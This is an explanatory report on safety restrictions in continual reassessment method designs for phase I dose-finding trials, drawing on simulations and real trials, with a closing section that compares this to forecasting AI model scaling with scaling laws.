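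In the rViscumin trial, investigators deliberately made an incoherent move by raising the dose right after patient 26's DLT. The increase was reasonable given all the evidence, because the safety committee had just reclassified an earlier DLT. But a DLT is new information about a dose that patients are taking now, while the estimate for the next level up is an extrapolation. Requiring at least one more result before an increase has little downside and guards against a bad extrapolation.

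### Making a design coherent

A team can guarantee coherence by using a design already proved coherent. *Incorporating Individual and Collective Ethics into Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (Bartroff and Lai, 2011) gives a general proof for designs that choose each dose by minimising an average penalty. The penalty must be a convex function of the dose, and the extra penalty for a higher dose over a lower one must never grow as the MTD rises. The squared distance from the MTD meets both conditions. A team that wants to start at the lowest level can also keep the original proof valid by making that level the prior guess of the MTD, as Park and Liu suggest. The drawback is that the skeleton may then assume more toxicity than the doctors expect.

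Another way is to have a computer check every possible outcome. In a trial of N patients treated one at a time, the results of the first N − 1 determine all the doses, so there are 2^(N − 1) sequences to check, or about 8.4 million for 24 patients. A two-stage design needs far fewer checks. Park and Liu explain that if the first stage and the model are each coherent, only the switch between them can violate coherence. The computer then only has to check each point at which the first DLT could occur, at most 23 cases for 24 patients. If a case fails, the team can shorten the first stage or change the skeleton.

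The simplest remedy is to forbid escalation immediately after a DLT. After a DLT, the trial chooses the best level among those no higher than the current one, and after a patient without a DLT, it chooses the best among those no lower. In the 12-patient example, patient 13 would be treated at level 2. If that patient had no DLT, the estimates would be 9 percent at level 2 and 23 percent at level 3, and patient 14 would move up to level 3. If patient 13 had a DLT, the estimates would be 17 and 34 percent, and the trial would stay at level 2. The restriction therefore delays the increase by one patient and makes it depend on that patient's result.

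Jia and colleagues call forced coherence ad hoc, and Cheung warns that restrictions need careful checking because they can themselves cause incompatibility. The restriction overrides the model when the two conflict but leaves the first stage and the skeleton unchanged, so the conflict may recur.

### Listing the next doses in advance

A team can find such conflicts before the trial opens by listing what the design would do after every possible result. Yap, Billingham and colleagues, including O'Quigley and Cheung, turned this into a routine method in *Dose Transition Pathways* (2017). A cohort of three patients has four possible results, so three cohorts have 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, possible histories. Ten cohorts would have more than a million, so Yap and colleagues recommend listing three cohorts at a time.

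Their example is the Viola trial, which started at level 3. The table shows the doses for the second and third cohorts:

| DLTs in cohort 1 | Cohort 2 gets | Cohort 3, if cohort 2 has no DLT | If it has 1 | If it has 2 | If it has 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 4 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
| 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 2 | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| 2 | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 1 | Stop | Stop |
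| 3 | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 1 | Stop | Stop |

A doctor can check this table without knowing any statistics. The dose never rises after a cohort with a DLT and never falls after a cohort without one. This is also true of the full list for three cohorts. The design is stricter than a 3+3 trial in one respect, because a single DLT in the first cohort lowers the dose, while the 3+3 rules would treat three more patients at the same dose.

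When the Viola doctors saw the first version of the list, they agreed with all the dose changes but not with the stopping rule. They did not want the trial to end before anyone had tried level 1, which was azacitidine without lenalidomide. They also wanted it to stop after the first cohort at level 1 only if at least two of the three patients had a DLT. To meet both requests, the statisticians set the rule to recommend stopping when there was more than a 72 percent chance that the true risk at level 1 exceeded 30 percent. This reduced the 64 histories to 52, since some now ended early. The statisticians then repeated the simulations to check that the design still performed well.

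The list also shows when doctors can use the look-ahead option to treat the next cohort early. If one patient in the first cohort has a DLT, and then the first two patients in the second cohort both have one, the third cohort will get level 1 whatever happens to the remaining patient. With updates after the third and sixth cohorts, Yap and colleagues needed two rounds of calculation instead of eight.

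The Matchpoint trial used a different model, which weighs benefit against harm, and its team used such lists at meetings to see which results would change the dose or stop the trial. *Implementing the EffTox dose-finding design in the Matchpoint trial* reports that the recommendations sometimes seemed counter-intuitive. It is better for doctors to discover this before a patient is waiting for a dose. Kovačević, Jaki and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Model Averaging for Partial Ordering Continual Reassessment Methods*, argue that doctors won't follow a design whose advice conflicts with the evidence from the trial, even if it did well in simulations. They add that a DLT should never lower the estimated risk of a dose known to be more toxic than the one given. This always holds with a single drug, but it can fail when a trial combines two drugs and nobody knows which combinations are more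 toxic.

### Building caution into the model

All the limits so far restrict how doctors may use the model's estimates without changing the estimates. Other statisticians changed the model or its rule for choosing a dose.

Lee and Cheung's method for choosing a skeleton is the mildest of these changes. The doctors state how far from the target a dose's risk may be and still be acceptable. For example, they might accept 25 percent give or take 5, which Wheeler and colleagues call an indifference interval. They also name the level they expect to be the MTD and give it the target as its skeleton value. The other values follow from a formula. With a target p, a margin δ and the power model, each level's value s gives the next level's value as:

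next value = s^(ln(p + δ) / ln(p − δ))

For 25 percent, give or take 5 percentage points, the exponent is 0.748. If level 3 is the prior guess, the skeleton is 8, 16, 25, 35 and 46 percent. With this spacing, when two neighbouring levels are equally good choices, their estimated risks are 20 and 30 percent. In a long enough trial, the method settles on a dose whose risk is within the interval.

The formula prevents badly spaced skeletons. *A web tool for designing and conducting phase I trials* gives the example of 12, 20, 21, 22 and 36 percent, which would make it hard to tell the middle three levels apart. But good spacing doesn't prevent early jumps. With the skeleton from the formula and the 1990 prior, if three patients at level 1 have no DLT, the next cohort goes straight to level 5. The prior therefore needs calibrating as well as the skeleton, and *TRAFIC*, the plan for a rheumatoid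 arthritis trial, describes calibrating both.

Babb, Rogatko and Zacks built caution into the choice of dose with a rule called escalation with overdose control, which limits the chance of exceeding the MTD to 25 percent. This limit is equivalent to counting an overdose as three times as bad as an underdose of the same size. In *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials*, Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010) prove that the rule is coherent. But many trials relax the limit towards 50 percent as data accumulate, and this can break coherence. In *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control*, Wheeler (2016) found that late in a simulated trial, raising the limit by 4 or 5 percentage points after a DLT could be enough to raise the dose. Relaxing the limit only after patients without a DLT avoids this problem.

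Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed a more flexible penalty and a two-parameter model in 2008. *Improving Safety of the Continual Reassessment Method via a Modified Allocation Rule* (Mozgunov and Jaki, 2018) describes a version for a target of 33 percent. A dose has no penalty if its true risk of toxicity is between 26 and 41 percent, a penalty of 1 if the risk is below 26 percent or between 41 and 66 percent, and a penalty of 2 if it is above 66 percent. The next patients get the dose with the lowest penalty, averaged over the posterior distribution. The approach has proved useful in practice, but its results can depend heavily on the chosen ranges and penalties.

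### A modified allocation rule

Mozgunov and Jaki wanted a rule with only one extra number to choose. They kept the one-parameter CRM but replaced the distance between the risk p and the target t with:

(p − t)² / (p^c × (1 − p)^(2 − c))

The trial chooses the dose with the lowest average value of this expression over the posterior. Setting c to twice the target gives the same choices as the original rule, and smaller values make the trial more cautious. Suppose the target is 30 percent and the estimated risks at two doses are 20 and 40 percent. The two doses tie under the original rule. Using just these point estimates, the new expression favours the higher dose if c is 1 and the lower one if c is 0.5.

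They compared the two rules in simulated trials with 30 patients, six levels and a target of 25 percent, running 40,000 trials for each position of the MTD. The cautious version here has c = 0.3:

| True MTD | Correct choice, original rule | Correct choice, cautious rule | Patients with a DLT, original rule | Patients with a DLT, cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 66% | 69% | 30% | 28% |
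| Level 2 | 46% | 48% | 26% | 23% |
| Level 3 | 46% | 46% | 24% | 21% |
| Level 4 | 45% | 45% | 22% | 19% |
| Level 5 | 44% | 43% | 21% | 18% |
| Level 6 | 61% | 60% | 17% | 15% |

The cautious rule led to nearly one fewer DLT per trial and found the right dose about as often. In a second set of simulations, with 40 patients and a target of 33 percent, an even more cautious version led to about as many DLTs as Babb and colleagues' rule with a fixed 25 percent limit. The cautious version was considerably more accurate, because the rule with the fixed limit often selected too low a dose.

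Mozgunov and Jaki also re-ran a real breast cancer trial of everolimus, given with two other drugs, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. In the real trial, three of six patients had a DLT on the lowest regimen, six of 17 on the middle one and seven of ten on the highest. They drew the re-run's results from these records but assumed that none of the first three patients on the lowest regimen had a DLT. Both rules led to the conclusion that even the lowest regimen was too toxic, the original rule after 21 patients and ten DLTs and the cautious rule after nine patients and four DLTs.

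The assumption produced much of this difference. Only six patients had taken the lowest regimen, and three of them had a DLT, so if the first three had none, the other three all did. The cautious rule returned to that regimen after a single DLT on the middle one, and DLTs in the next three patients ended the trial. If the six results came in random order, the first three would be free of DLTs only one time in 20. After any other start, both rules kept every patient on the lowest regimen.

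### Comparing the two kinds of caution

In the everolimus re-run, the cautious rule did not change the first increase. After three patients without a DLT, both rules selected the highest regimen, and only the ban on skipping levels kept the second cohort on the middle one.

The Paris trial allows a broader comparison. The table applies each rule to the same model and prior after the first three patients had no DLT at 0.5 mg:

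| Rule | Dose for the second cohort |
|---|---|
| Original CRM | 6 mg |
| Mozgunov and Jaki, with c = 0.3 | 6 mg |
| Neuenschwander's penalties, as set for a 33% target | 5 mg |
| Babb's limit of 25% | 3 mg |
| No skipping | 1 mg |
| What the investigators gave | 3 mg |

Mozgunov and Jaki's rule fails here because its penalty grows without limit as a dose's risk approaches zero. The Paris prior gives so much weight to very steep curves that the average penalty is infinite at every dose except 6 mg. Neuenschwander's penalties rank 6 mg last of the five doses, but the average penalty is 0.93 at 5 mg and 0.94 at 3 mg, so a small change in the prior could reverse the choice between those two. All these rules rely on the posterior, so if the assumptions behind it are wrong, the built-in caution is wrong too. The ban on skipping doses gives 1 mg whenever an increase is recommended, whatever the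 model or prior.

But the ban sets the dose at 1 mg even if there are good reasons to go higher, such as the Chinese data that the Paris doctors had. The rule against escalating after a DLT is just as blunt. It forbids an increase whether two or twenty patients in a row had no DLT before that one. It also permits an increase after one patient without a DLT, even if the three patients before all had one, and then only the model's estimates keep the dose down.

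Before the first DLT, the model has little data, so an outside limit provides most of the caution. Later, when the trial is moving between neighbouring levels, a ban on skipping rarely applies, but a penalty on overdoses still affects the choice for every patient. A team that uses both a limit and a penalty has to check them together, because each patient whom a limit keeps below the model's recommendation widens the gap that can lead to an increase after a DLT. If a restriction repeatedly overrides the model in the list of pathways, the first stage is probably too slow for the skeleton, and the team should change one of them before the trial opens.

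## What simulations and real trials show

In *Some practical improvements in the continual reassessment method for phase I studies* (1995), Goodman, Zahurak and Piantadosi reported the first thorough test of the safety changes. In reply to Korn's team, they simulated a version of the CRM that treated patients in cohorts of more than one and raised the dose by at most one level at a time. Compared with the original method, this version made trials 50 to 67 percent shorter and DLTs 20 to 35 percent less frequent, with little loss of accuracy.

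### Which change did what

The shorter trials came from treating patients in cohorts, because a limit on dose increases cannot shorten a trial. *A comprehensive comparison of the continual reassessment method to the standard 3+3* (Iasonos, Wilton and colleagues, 2008) reports that Goodman's simulated CRM trials needed 18 to 20 patients whether they were treated one, two or three at a time. If every cohort takes equally long to assess, treating patients in twos halves the length of such a trial, and treating them in threes cuts it by two thirds. With six dose levels, the standard design needed three fewer patients on average than the CRM.

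The drop in DLTs is harder to divide between the two changes, because each depends on the other. The six-level example shows why. Suppose the trial starts at level 1 with the power model and the 1990 prior, and nobody has a DLT:

| Design | Levels for patients 1 to 6 | Patient 6's risk if the skeleton is right |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, no limit | 1, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 50% |
| One at a time, one level at most | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 50% |
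| In threes, no limit | 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4 | 35% |
| In threes, one level at most | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2 | 10% |

The limit alone barely slows the trial, because the dose can still rise one level with each new patient. Using cohorts without the limit still allows the jump from level 1 to level 4. Together, the two changes keep all six patients at or below half the target risk, so it makes little sense to credit either one with a fixed share of the 20 to 35 percent.

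### Eight scenarios

Iasonos's team worked at a New York cancer hospital that wanted a policy on which design to use. They simulated 1,000 trials for each of eight sets of true risks, with a target of 25 percent. The first CRM version in the table starts at the prior guess, treats one patient at a time and never rises by more than one level. The two-stage version starts at level 1 and has the same limit, and the cohort version starts at level 1 and treats patients in threes. The percentages show how often each design chose the true MTD:

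| Dose levels | Prior guess | True MTD | CRM, one at a time | Two-stage CRM | CRM in threes | 3+3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 63% | 63% | 61% | 39% |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 67% | 69% | 69% | 33% |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 57% | 59% | 63% | 26% |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 61% | 66% | 65% | 32% |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 23% |
| 8 | 6 | 7 | 20% | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | 48% | 50% | 48% | 41% |
| 8 | 6 | 4 | 43% | 42% | 47% | 26% |

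The three CRM versions were about equally accurate, so the safety changes barely reduced accuracy. All three were usually much more accurate than the 3+3 design. All the designs scored poorly in the sixth row, but picking the wrong level between 7 and 8 would have mattered little because their true risks were 24 and 28 percent.

The more cautious designs treated a much smaller share of patients at the MTD, which matters to patients who hope the drug will work. In the five-level scenarios, the one-at-a-time version treated 44 to 55 percent of its patients at that dose, compared with 20 to 23 percent for the cohort version and 13 to 18 percent for the 3+3 design.

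Iasonos and colleagues counted DLTs but did not report how many patients each design overdosed. Most of their scenarios also left little room for overdosing. In the first five, the MTD was the top level, and in the sixth, the level above it was only slightly more toxic. The last two scenarios are therefore better tests of safety. When the MTD was level 4 of 8, the one-at-a-time version had a median of six DLTs among 20 patients, and the cohort version had a median of three in trials that typically treated 21. When the MTD was level 2, the one-at-a-time version had a median of six among 20, and the cohort version had five among about 18. The 3+3 design had a median of three DLTs in both scenarios, and it needed only about 12 patients when the MTD was level 2.

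A further comparison tested the one-level limit by itself. Removing it from the one-at-a-time version changed accuracy by at most two percentage points, and the median number of DLTs stayed the same in seven of the eight scenarios. Iasonos and colleagues concluded that trials can use the limit without losing efficiency. The scenarios can't rule out that the limit protects patients, because in the first six a jump could only take patients to a dose with a true risk of 28 percent or less.

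The exception was the scenario with the MTD at level 2, where removing the limit raised the median from six DLTs to seven. The first patient there received level 4, which had a 50 percent risk of a DLT. Rerunning the calculation shows that, if this patient had no DLT, the second patient received level 7 (63 percent risk) without the limit and level 5 (55 percent risk) with it. The trial was already far above the MTD by then, and only a lower starting dose could have prevented that. None of the scenarios resembled the Paris trial, where the danger was a jump after a low starting dose.

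Iasonos's team also simulated a version that started at level 1, kept the one-level limit and could treat a new patient while waiting for one earlier result. When the MTD was level 4 of 8, this version had a median of four DLTs instead of six and was just as accurate. When the MTD was level 2, the median was still six. This version also removed much of the delay caused by waiting for each patient's result before treating the next. With two or three patients arriving each month, trials that always waited took about five months longer than those using the 3+3 design.

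### How many patients a trial needs

The number of dose levels largely determines which design needs more patients. With five levels, the 3+3 trials used about 18 patients and the CRM trials a fixed 20. With eight levels and an MTD near the top, the 3+3 trials typically used 27, because they had to treat patients in groups of three at every level on the way up. The CRM trials still used 20, and in two of the three scenarios they chose the right dose about twice as often as the 3+3 trials.

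Twenty patients are enough to pick a dose but too few to measure its risk precisely. In a second set of simulations, Iasonos and colleagues let CRM trials continue until the 90 percent interval for the risk of a DLT at the chosen dose lay between 10 and 35 percent. With five dose levels and a maximum of 30 patients, only about a quarter to a third of trials met this condition. With eight levels and a maximum of 48, between half and four fifths did. So even a design that usually finds the right dose may leave doctors unable to say whether one patient in ten or one in three will have a DLT.

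More elaborate designs can't be much more accurate than the CRM. *Impact of model complexity on adaptive dose-finding methods* (Iasonos and Wages, 2020) describes a simulation benchmark that uses information no real trial could have, namely whether each simulated patient would have had a DLT at every dose, including doses the patient never took. Over 18 scenarios with 20 to 30 patients, the CRM had an average accuracy score of 0.595, against 0.655 for the benchmark. That is 91 percent of what was possible, so most of the remaining errors come from having few patients.

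### Where the advantage shrinks

Most comparisons use five or more dose levels, but many trials have fewer. Hinsley (2019), in *Selected Abstracts from the 2019 NCRI Cancer Conference*, simulated trials with three levels, at most 18 patients and an upper limit on toxicity of one in three. She tried three priors and two cohort sizes under six sets of true risks, with 10,000 trials for each set. The table shows how often each design chose the right dose:

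| Design | Average | Range over the six sets |
|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 46% | 30–63% |
| CRM, prior 1, in threes | 49% | 28–92% |
| CRM, prior 1, in twos | 39% | 12–84% |
| CRM, prior 2, in threes | 36% | 10–81% |
| CRM, prior 2, in twos | 39% | 10–84% |
| CRM, prior 3, in threes | 46% | 20–56% |
| CRM, prior 3, in twos | 41% | 21–63% |

Only one of the six CRM versions clearly did better than the 3+3 design on average, and four did worse. The ranges matter more than the averages. With the first prior and cohorts of three, the CRM chose the right dose 92 percent of the time when the true risks suited it and 28 percent when they did not. Hinsley concludes that with three dose levels, the CRM has an advantage only if doctors can predict the risks well or the trial enrols more patients.

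This is compatible with the New York results. A 3+3 trial with three dose levels can reach the top one after six patients, so using a model can't shorten the escalation much. In the New York scenarios, the 3+3 design did worst when the MTD was the highest of many levels, and it came within seven to nine points of the CRM when the MTD was level 2 of 8.

Safety rules also do less to protect the patients who take the drug after the trial. James, Symeonides and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of various continual reassessment method models for dose-escalation phase 1 oncology*, simulated a CRM with most of the usual limits. It started at the lowest dose, treated patients in threes until the first DLT and never skipped a level. They defined the MTD as the highest dose with a risk of at most 33 percent and tried six skeletons on eight dose-toxicity curves. These are the averages for the 3+3 design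 and for the most and least accurate skeletons:

| Design | Right dose | Too low | Too high | No dose found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 50% | 37% | 5% | 8% |
| CRM, "conservative" skeleton | 64% | 19% | 14% | 3% |
| CRM, "aggressive" skeleton | 54% | 14% | 29% | 3% |

The CRM was right more often than the 3+3 design, but when it was wrong, it was much more likely to recommend too high a dose. With a third skeleton, it recommended too high a dose 31 percent of the time. Limits on each step control how a trial reaches a dose but have little influence on which dose the model picks at the end. The comparison is slightly unfair to the 3+3 design, which in effect aims for a risk well below 33 percent and so often intentionally stops one level lower.

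The averages also don't show that the CRM sometimes did worse than the 3+3 design. One of the eight curves came from the AZD3514 trial, in which risk rose steeply above 1,000 mg. On that curve, the 3+3 design found the right dose in 65 percent of simulations. The CRM did worse with four of its six skeletons, and with the worst of them it found the right dose in 35 percent.

### Two brain tumour trials

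Real trials show whether doctors can run a design and what happens when the starting assumptions are wrong. *Practical implementation of a modified continual reassessment method for dose-finding trials* (Piantadosi, Fisher and Grossman, 1998) described two trials of 9-aminocamptothecin in patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. The patients also took anti-seizure drugs, which make the liver break down many other drugs faster. None of the first 22 patients had a DLT at the accepted MTD of 850 micrograms per square metre a day, so the doctors began looking for a higher dose.

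These trials had no fixed dose levels. The model calculated a dose to the microgram, so a rule against skipping levels had nothing to act on. The doctors used a two-parameter logistic curve and controlled its upper end with a guess, which they entered as if it were data. In the trial for newly diagnosed patients, they told the model that nine out of ten imaginary patients had had a DLT at 2,000 micrograms. This kept the next dose below 2,000. The trial then went as follows:

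| Dose (micrograms) | Patients | DLTs | Next dose from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,260 | 4 | 0 | 1,865 |
| 1,865 | 4 | 2 | 1,740 |
| 1,740 | 3 | 1 | 1,776 |

One of the four results at 1,865 micrograms arrived only after the model had chosen 1,740. The last recommendation differed from the dose before it by less than 10 percent, so the trial stopped after 11 patients and recommended 1,776 micrograms. Piantadosi and his co-authors report that nobody received a dangerously high dose. They calculate that a conventional trial with 15 percent steps would have needed at least 18 patients and treated some of them at 2,011 micrograms. The second trial, in patients whose tumour had returned, reached a recommendation of 1,611 micrograms after nine patients, two of whom had a DLT.

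The saving in patients is less certain than it appears, because nobody ran the conventional trial. With 25 percent dose steps from the same starting dose, the same way of counting gives an estimate of 15 patients for that trial instead of 18. Stopping after 11 patients also leaves the risk at the recommended dose very uncertain, and no patient in the trial had taken exactly that dose.

The guess at 2,000 micrograms almost entirely determined the size of the first increase. With no real DLTs yet, the doctors could not tell from the data how steeply the risk rose. A curve half as steep as the published one fits those early data almost as well and gives a next dose of about 1,720 micrograms, while steeper curves give doses closer to 2,000. The doctors' guess was sensible, and the resulting dose of 1,865 micrograms proved only slightly too high. With a guess of 3,000, the same method could have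 given patients a much higher dose. Piantadosi and colleagues note that an explicit limit on the size of each increase would also have worked.

### Fifty-three trials

Iasonos and O'Quigley (2014), in *Adaptive dose-finding studies*, reviewed 53 cancer trials from 2003 to 2013 that had used the CRM or a closely related design. A typical trial tested five dose levels over two years. On average, 18 percent of patients had a DLT, and 74 percent received the dose selected as the MTD or a neighbouring level. At levels above the MTD, the average DLT rate was 36 percent. Iasonos and O'Quigley concluded that these designs are safe.

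Those figures ease the worst fear, that a model would give many patients very toxic doses. Iasonos and Wages add that the average target DLT rate in these trials was 26 percent, so DLTs were less common than the doctors had been willing to accept. The 74 percent is less impressive, because a trial that spread its patients evenly across five dose levels would have 60 percent at or next to the MTD if the MTD was one of the middle three.

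The shares of patients given low and high doses were also similar to those under the older design. In the 53 trials, 41 percent of patients received less than the MTD and 19 percent received more. In the review of 41 real 3+3 trials, about 45 percent received too little and about 20 percent too much. The two sets of trials tested different drugs, so the comparison doesn't prove that the designs perform equally well, but it shows no sign of the large gains seen in simulations.

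The review can't show what the safety rules contributed, because it has no comparison group of trials without them and it combines several designs. Of the 53 trials, 23 used the CRM with fixed doses, nine used continuous doses, 12 used the overdose limit of Babb and colleagues, eight used the time-to-event version and one used milder side effects. Any of these designs can include a low starting dose, cohorts or a limit on dose increases. The review also measures overdosing against each trial's own MTD, so if that dose was too high, the patients who took it still count as correctly treated.

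Comparing these trials with 3+3 trials wouldn't solve the problem, because doctors choose designs to suit their drugs. Le Tourneau, Gan and colleagues (2012), in *Efficiency of New Dose Escalation Designs in Dose-Finding Phase I Trials*, examined 84 first-in-human trials of targeted drugs. Trials with a modified CRM explored a median of ten dose levels, compared with six in 3+3 trials. DLT rates are also hard to compare. According to *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology*, CRM trials usually aim for 20 to 30 percent, while a 3+3 trial usually accepts one DLT in six patients.

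### A trial that needed its limits

Iasonos and Wages name three of the 53 trials as problem cases. In a prostate cancer trial of imatinib with docetaxel, eight of the ten patients treated above the MTD had a DLT. In a pancreatic cancer trial, four of the eight patients treated above the MTD had one. That trial used the time-to-event CRM, which can go wrong when patients enrol quickly and side effects appear slowly.

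In the third case, a real trial, the rules conflicted with the model. The trial had ten dose levels from 1 to 50 milligrams, and the skeleton put the prior guess of the MTD at the top dose, with a 30 percent risk at 50 milligrams and 17 percent or less at every other level. The doctors started at 1 milligram anyway. None of the first 16 patients had a DLT, and the model recommended 50 milligrams after each one. The doctors instead went up gradually to 10 milligrams, then skipped two levels to 25. Both patients who took 25 milligrams had a DLT, and the model then recommended 40.

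If the doctors had followed the model from the start, the second patient would have received 50 times the first dose. Their caution prevented that but led to the later conflict, because the 16 results at low doses had lowered the estimated risk at 50 milligrams to 5 percent. Two DLTs raised that estimate to 47 percent, and 40 milligrams then had the estimated risk closest to the target. A rule against escalating after a DLT would have blocked the increase to 40 milligrams.

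Iasonos and Wages believe instead that a well-calibrated model needs no ad hoc rules to correct it, and they show a re-run of the trial with a skeleton that puts the prior guess at 1 milligram. The doses then rise quickly but sensibly, and never right after a DLT. Better calibration clearly helps. But the first three patients in the re-run receive 1, 5 and 15 milligrams, and many doctors would object to those jumps with a new drug. At the end, the model recommends 25 milligrams. Doctors would be right to overrule that recommendation, because all four simulated patients at that dose had a DLT and none of the 14 at lower doses did. A one-parameter curve with this skeleton can't rise that steeply, so its estimate of the risk at 25 milligrams is lower than the observed rate, as if some of those DLTs were bad luck.

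### Present practice

Few phase I trials use the CRM. Wheeler and colleagues cite reviews in which model-based designs made up 1.6 percent of phase I trials published between 1991 and 2006 and 5.4 percent of those between 2008 and 2014. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* reports a share of about 10 percent for 2020 to 2022, compared with 74 percent for the 3+3 design. In the same review, 96 percent of trials started at the lowest dose, so the original idea of starting at the prior guess has nearly disappeared.

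Wheeler's team recommends, by default, a cautious start, small cohorts, the no-skipping rule and a rule that stops the trial if there is a high chance, for example 90 percent, that even the lowest dose is riskier than the target. In the six-level example, with the power model and the 1990 prior, a 90 percent threshold would stop the trial if two of the first three patients at level 1 had a DLT, because the chance would then be 93 percent. If only one of the three had a DLT, the chance would be 64 percent and the trial would continue. The 3+3 design would also stop in the first case and continue in the second.

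Wheeler's team advise testing the design in simulations that include extreme cases, such as several doses far below the MTD followed by one far above it. The New York scenarios had no such case. A committee of doctors also reviews each recommendation during the trial and may choose a different dose.

Some teams add further limits. In *Early Intravenous Beta-Blockade with Esmolol in Adults with Severe Traumatic Brain Injury*, Thomas, Hayes and colleagues (2024) tested a drug that slows the heart in patients with severe head injuries. A DLT meant that the pressure driving blood through the brain stayed too low for hours despite treatment. Because this could injure the brain further, they set the target DLT rate at only 10 percent. They treated patients in threes at up to seven dose levels and did not allow any increase between the first and second cohorts, so at least six patients would receive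 the lowest dose before anyone received level 2, which was twice as high.

Nobody had a DLT in the first two cohorts or at level 2, but one patient at level 3 did. The next three patients received level 2 without a DLT, and one more received level 3 before the trial ended. By then the trial had treated 16 of a planned maximum of 24 patients and had run past its funded time. The estimated risks were 7 percent at level 2 and 11 percent at level 3. By the usual CRM rule, level 3 would have been the MTD because its estimated risk was closer to 10 percent. Thomas and colleagues had defined the MTD as the highest dose with a risk below 10 percent, so they chose level 2. The single DLT in the whole trial gave little evidence of a difference between the two levels, and the choice depended on the stricter definition.

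The extra cohort at the lowest dose added only modest protection. If the true risk of a DLT at that dose had been 20 percent, twice the target, the chance of seeing none would still have been 26 percent with six patients, compared with 51 percent with three. The extra cohort also meant that three more patients received a dose later judged lower than necessary. That trade-off may be reasonable for patients who could not consent because their injuries had left them unconscious.

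Newer designs keep the same kinds of limits even when they add other information to the model. Lee and Ji's 2025 design, for example, adds measurements of how the body processes a drug and still keeps such limits. Regulators expect sentinel dosing and may also ask to see the simulations behind a design, according to Wheeler and colleagues.

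## How forecasts guide the scaling of AI systems, and how they have erred

AI developers also choose the size of their next training run partly from curves fitted to smaller runs. The nearest equivalent of a dose is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers set most of it before training starts, when they decide how many chips to use and for how long.

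Effective compute adjusts the raw number of operations for improvements in method. If a developer uses three times as many operations as last time and has also found a way to get the same result from half as many, effective compute has risen sixfold. This figure is only an estimate, because a method that halves the operations a small model needs may reduce them by more or less than half for a large one.

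Developers can also vary how many people can use a finished model, which tools it can operate and how long it can work before a person checks the result. This kind of dose is easier to raise in small steps, and a developer can lower it again. Google DeepMind gave only selected users access to Gemini 4 Argon when it introduced the model in September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

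Before scaling up, developers may try to forecast the new model's training loss, its scores on particular tasks, and its dangerous abilities or misbehaviour. Forecasts of training loss have the best record.

### Fitting a scaling law

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its training loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3.2 corresponds to a typical probability of 4 percent, and a loss of 2.3 to 10 percent.

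A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates the loss to compute. A common form is:

L = E + A × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E is a floor that the loss can't go below, however much compute is used. A and b set the height and steepness of the curve. The developer estimates E, A and b from small training runs, whereas the CRM estimates only one number.

Suppose three small runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before, end with losses of 3.20, 2.90 and 2.66. The improvement shrank from 0.30 to 0.24, a factor of 0.8. Under this formula, every further tenfold increase brings 80 percent of the previous improvement. All the improvements together then add up to 0.30/(1 − 0.8), or 1.5, which puts the floor at 1.70. The table shows the forecasts for larger runs, and what they would have been if the third loss had come out at 2.65:

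| Compute, relative to the largest small run | Forecast with a third loss of 2.66 | Forecast with a third loss of 2.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 2.31 | 2.27 |
| 10,000 times | 2.09 | 2.00 |

A difference of 0.01 in one small run grows to 0.09 at the far end of the curve. Developers reduce this error by fitting the curve to many more than three runs, but it still grows the further they extrapolate.

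The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. The prediction extrapolated much further than any phase I trial does, and it worked because the small models were trained with the same method as GPT-4.

A scaling law can be wrong if the small runs behind it share a flaw. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. They then trained a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as the earlier Gopher but a quarter of the size and over four times the text,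 and Chinchilla did better. The 2020 law had overestimated the value of a larger model relative to more text.

### Scores on particular tasks

Nobody buys or fears a model because of its training loss. What matters is whether it can fix a program or plan an attack, and such abilities can rise abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent:

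| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A developer who measured only completed tasks would see almost no successes at 80 percent accuracy per step and might conclude that the ability was far off. Measuring each step would show the progress earlier. But *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what small runs can predict, concludes that choosing the measure carefully removes only some of the irregularity. On some tasks larger models do worse, and on others scores fall and then rise again as models grow.

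GPT-4's result on a task called hindsight neglect is an example of such a reversal. The task asks whether a bet was sensible given the odds, in cases where a good bet lost or a bad one won. Larger models had done worse at it, so a forecaster extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to fail. According to OpenAI's technical report, GPT-4 did very well.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, collected existing data on how task scores relate to loss. They found a close fit to a linear trend in only 39 percent of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. A curve of another shape might fit some of the other 61 percent, but a developer would have to know the shape before training the large model, and small runs may not reveal it.

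A model's average performance over many tasks is easier to predict than its performance on a single task. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) proposes a law that predicts a model's average error over many tasks from its loss, and leaves predictions for individual tasks to future work. Averaging helps because an unexpected result on one task has little effect on the average. This makes averages less useful for safety, since the task with the unexpected result may be the dangerous one.

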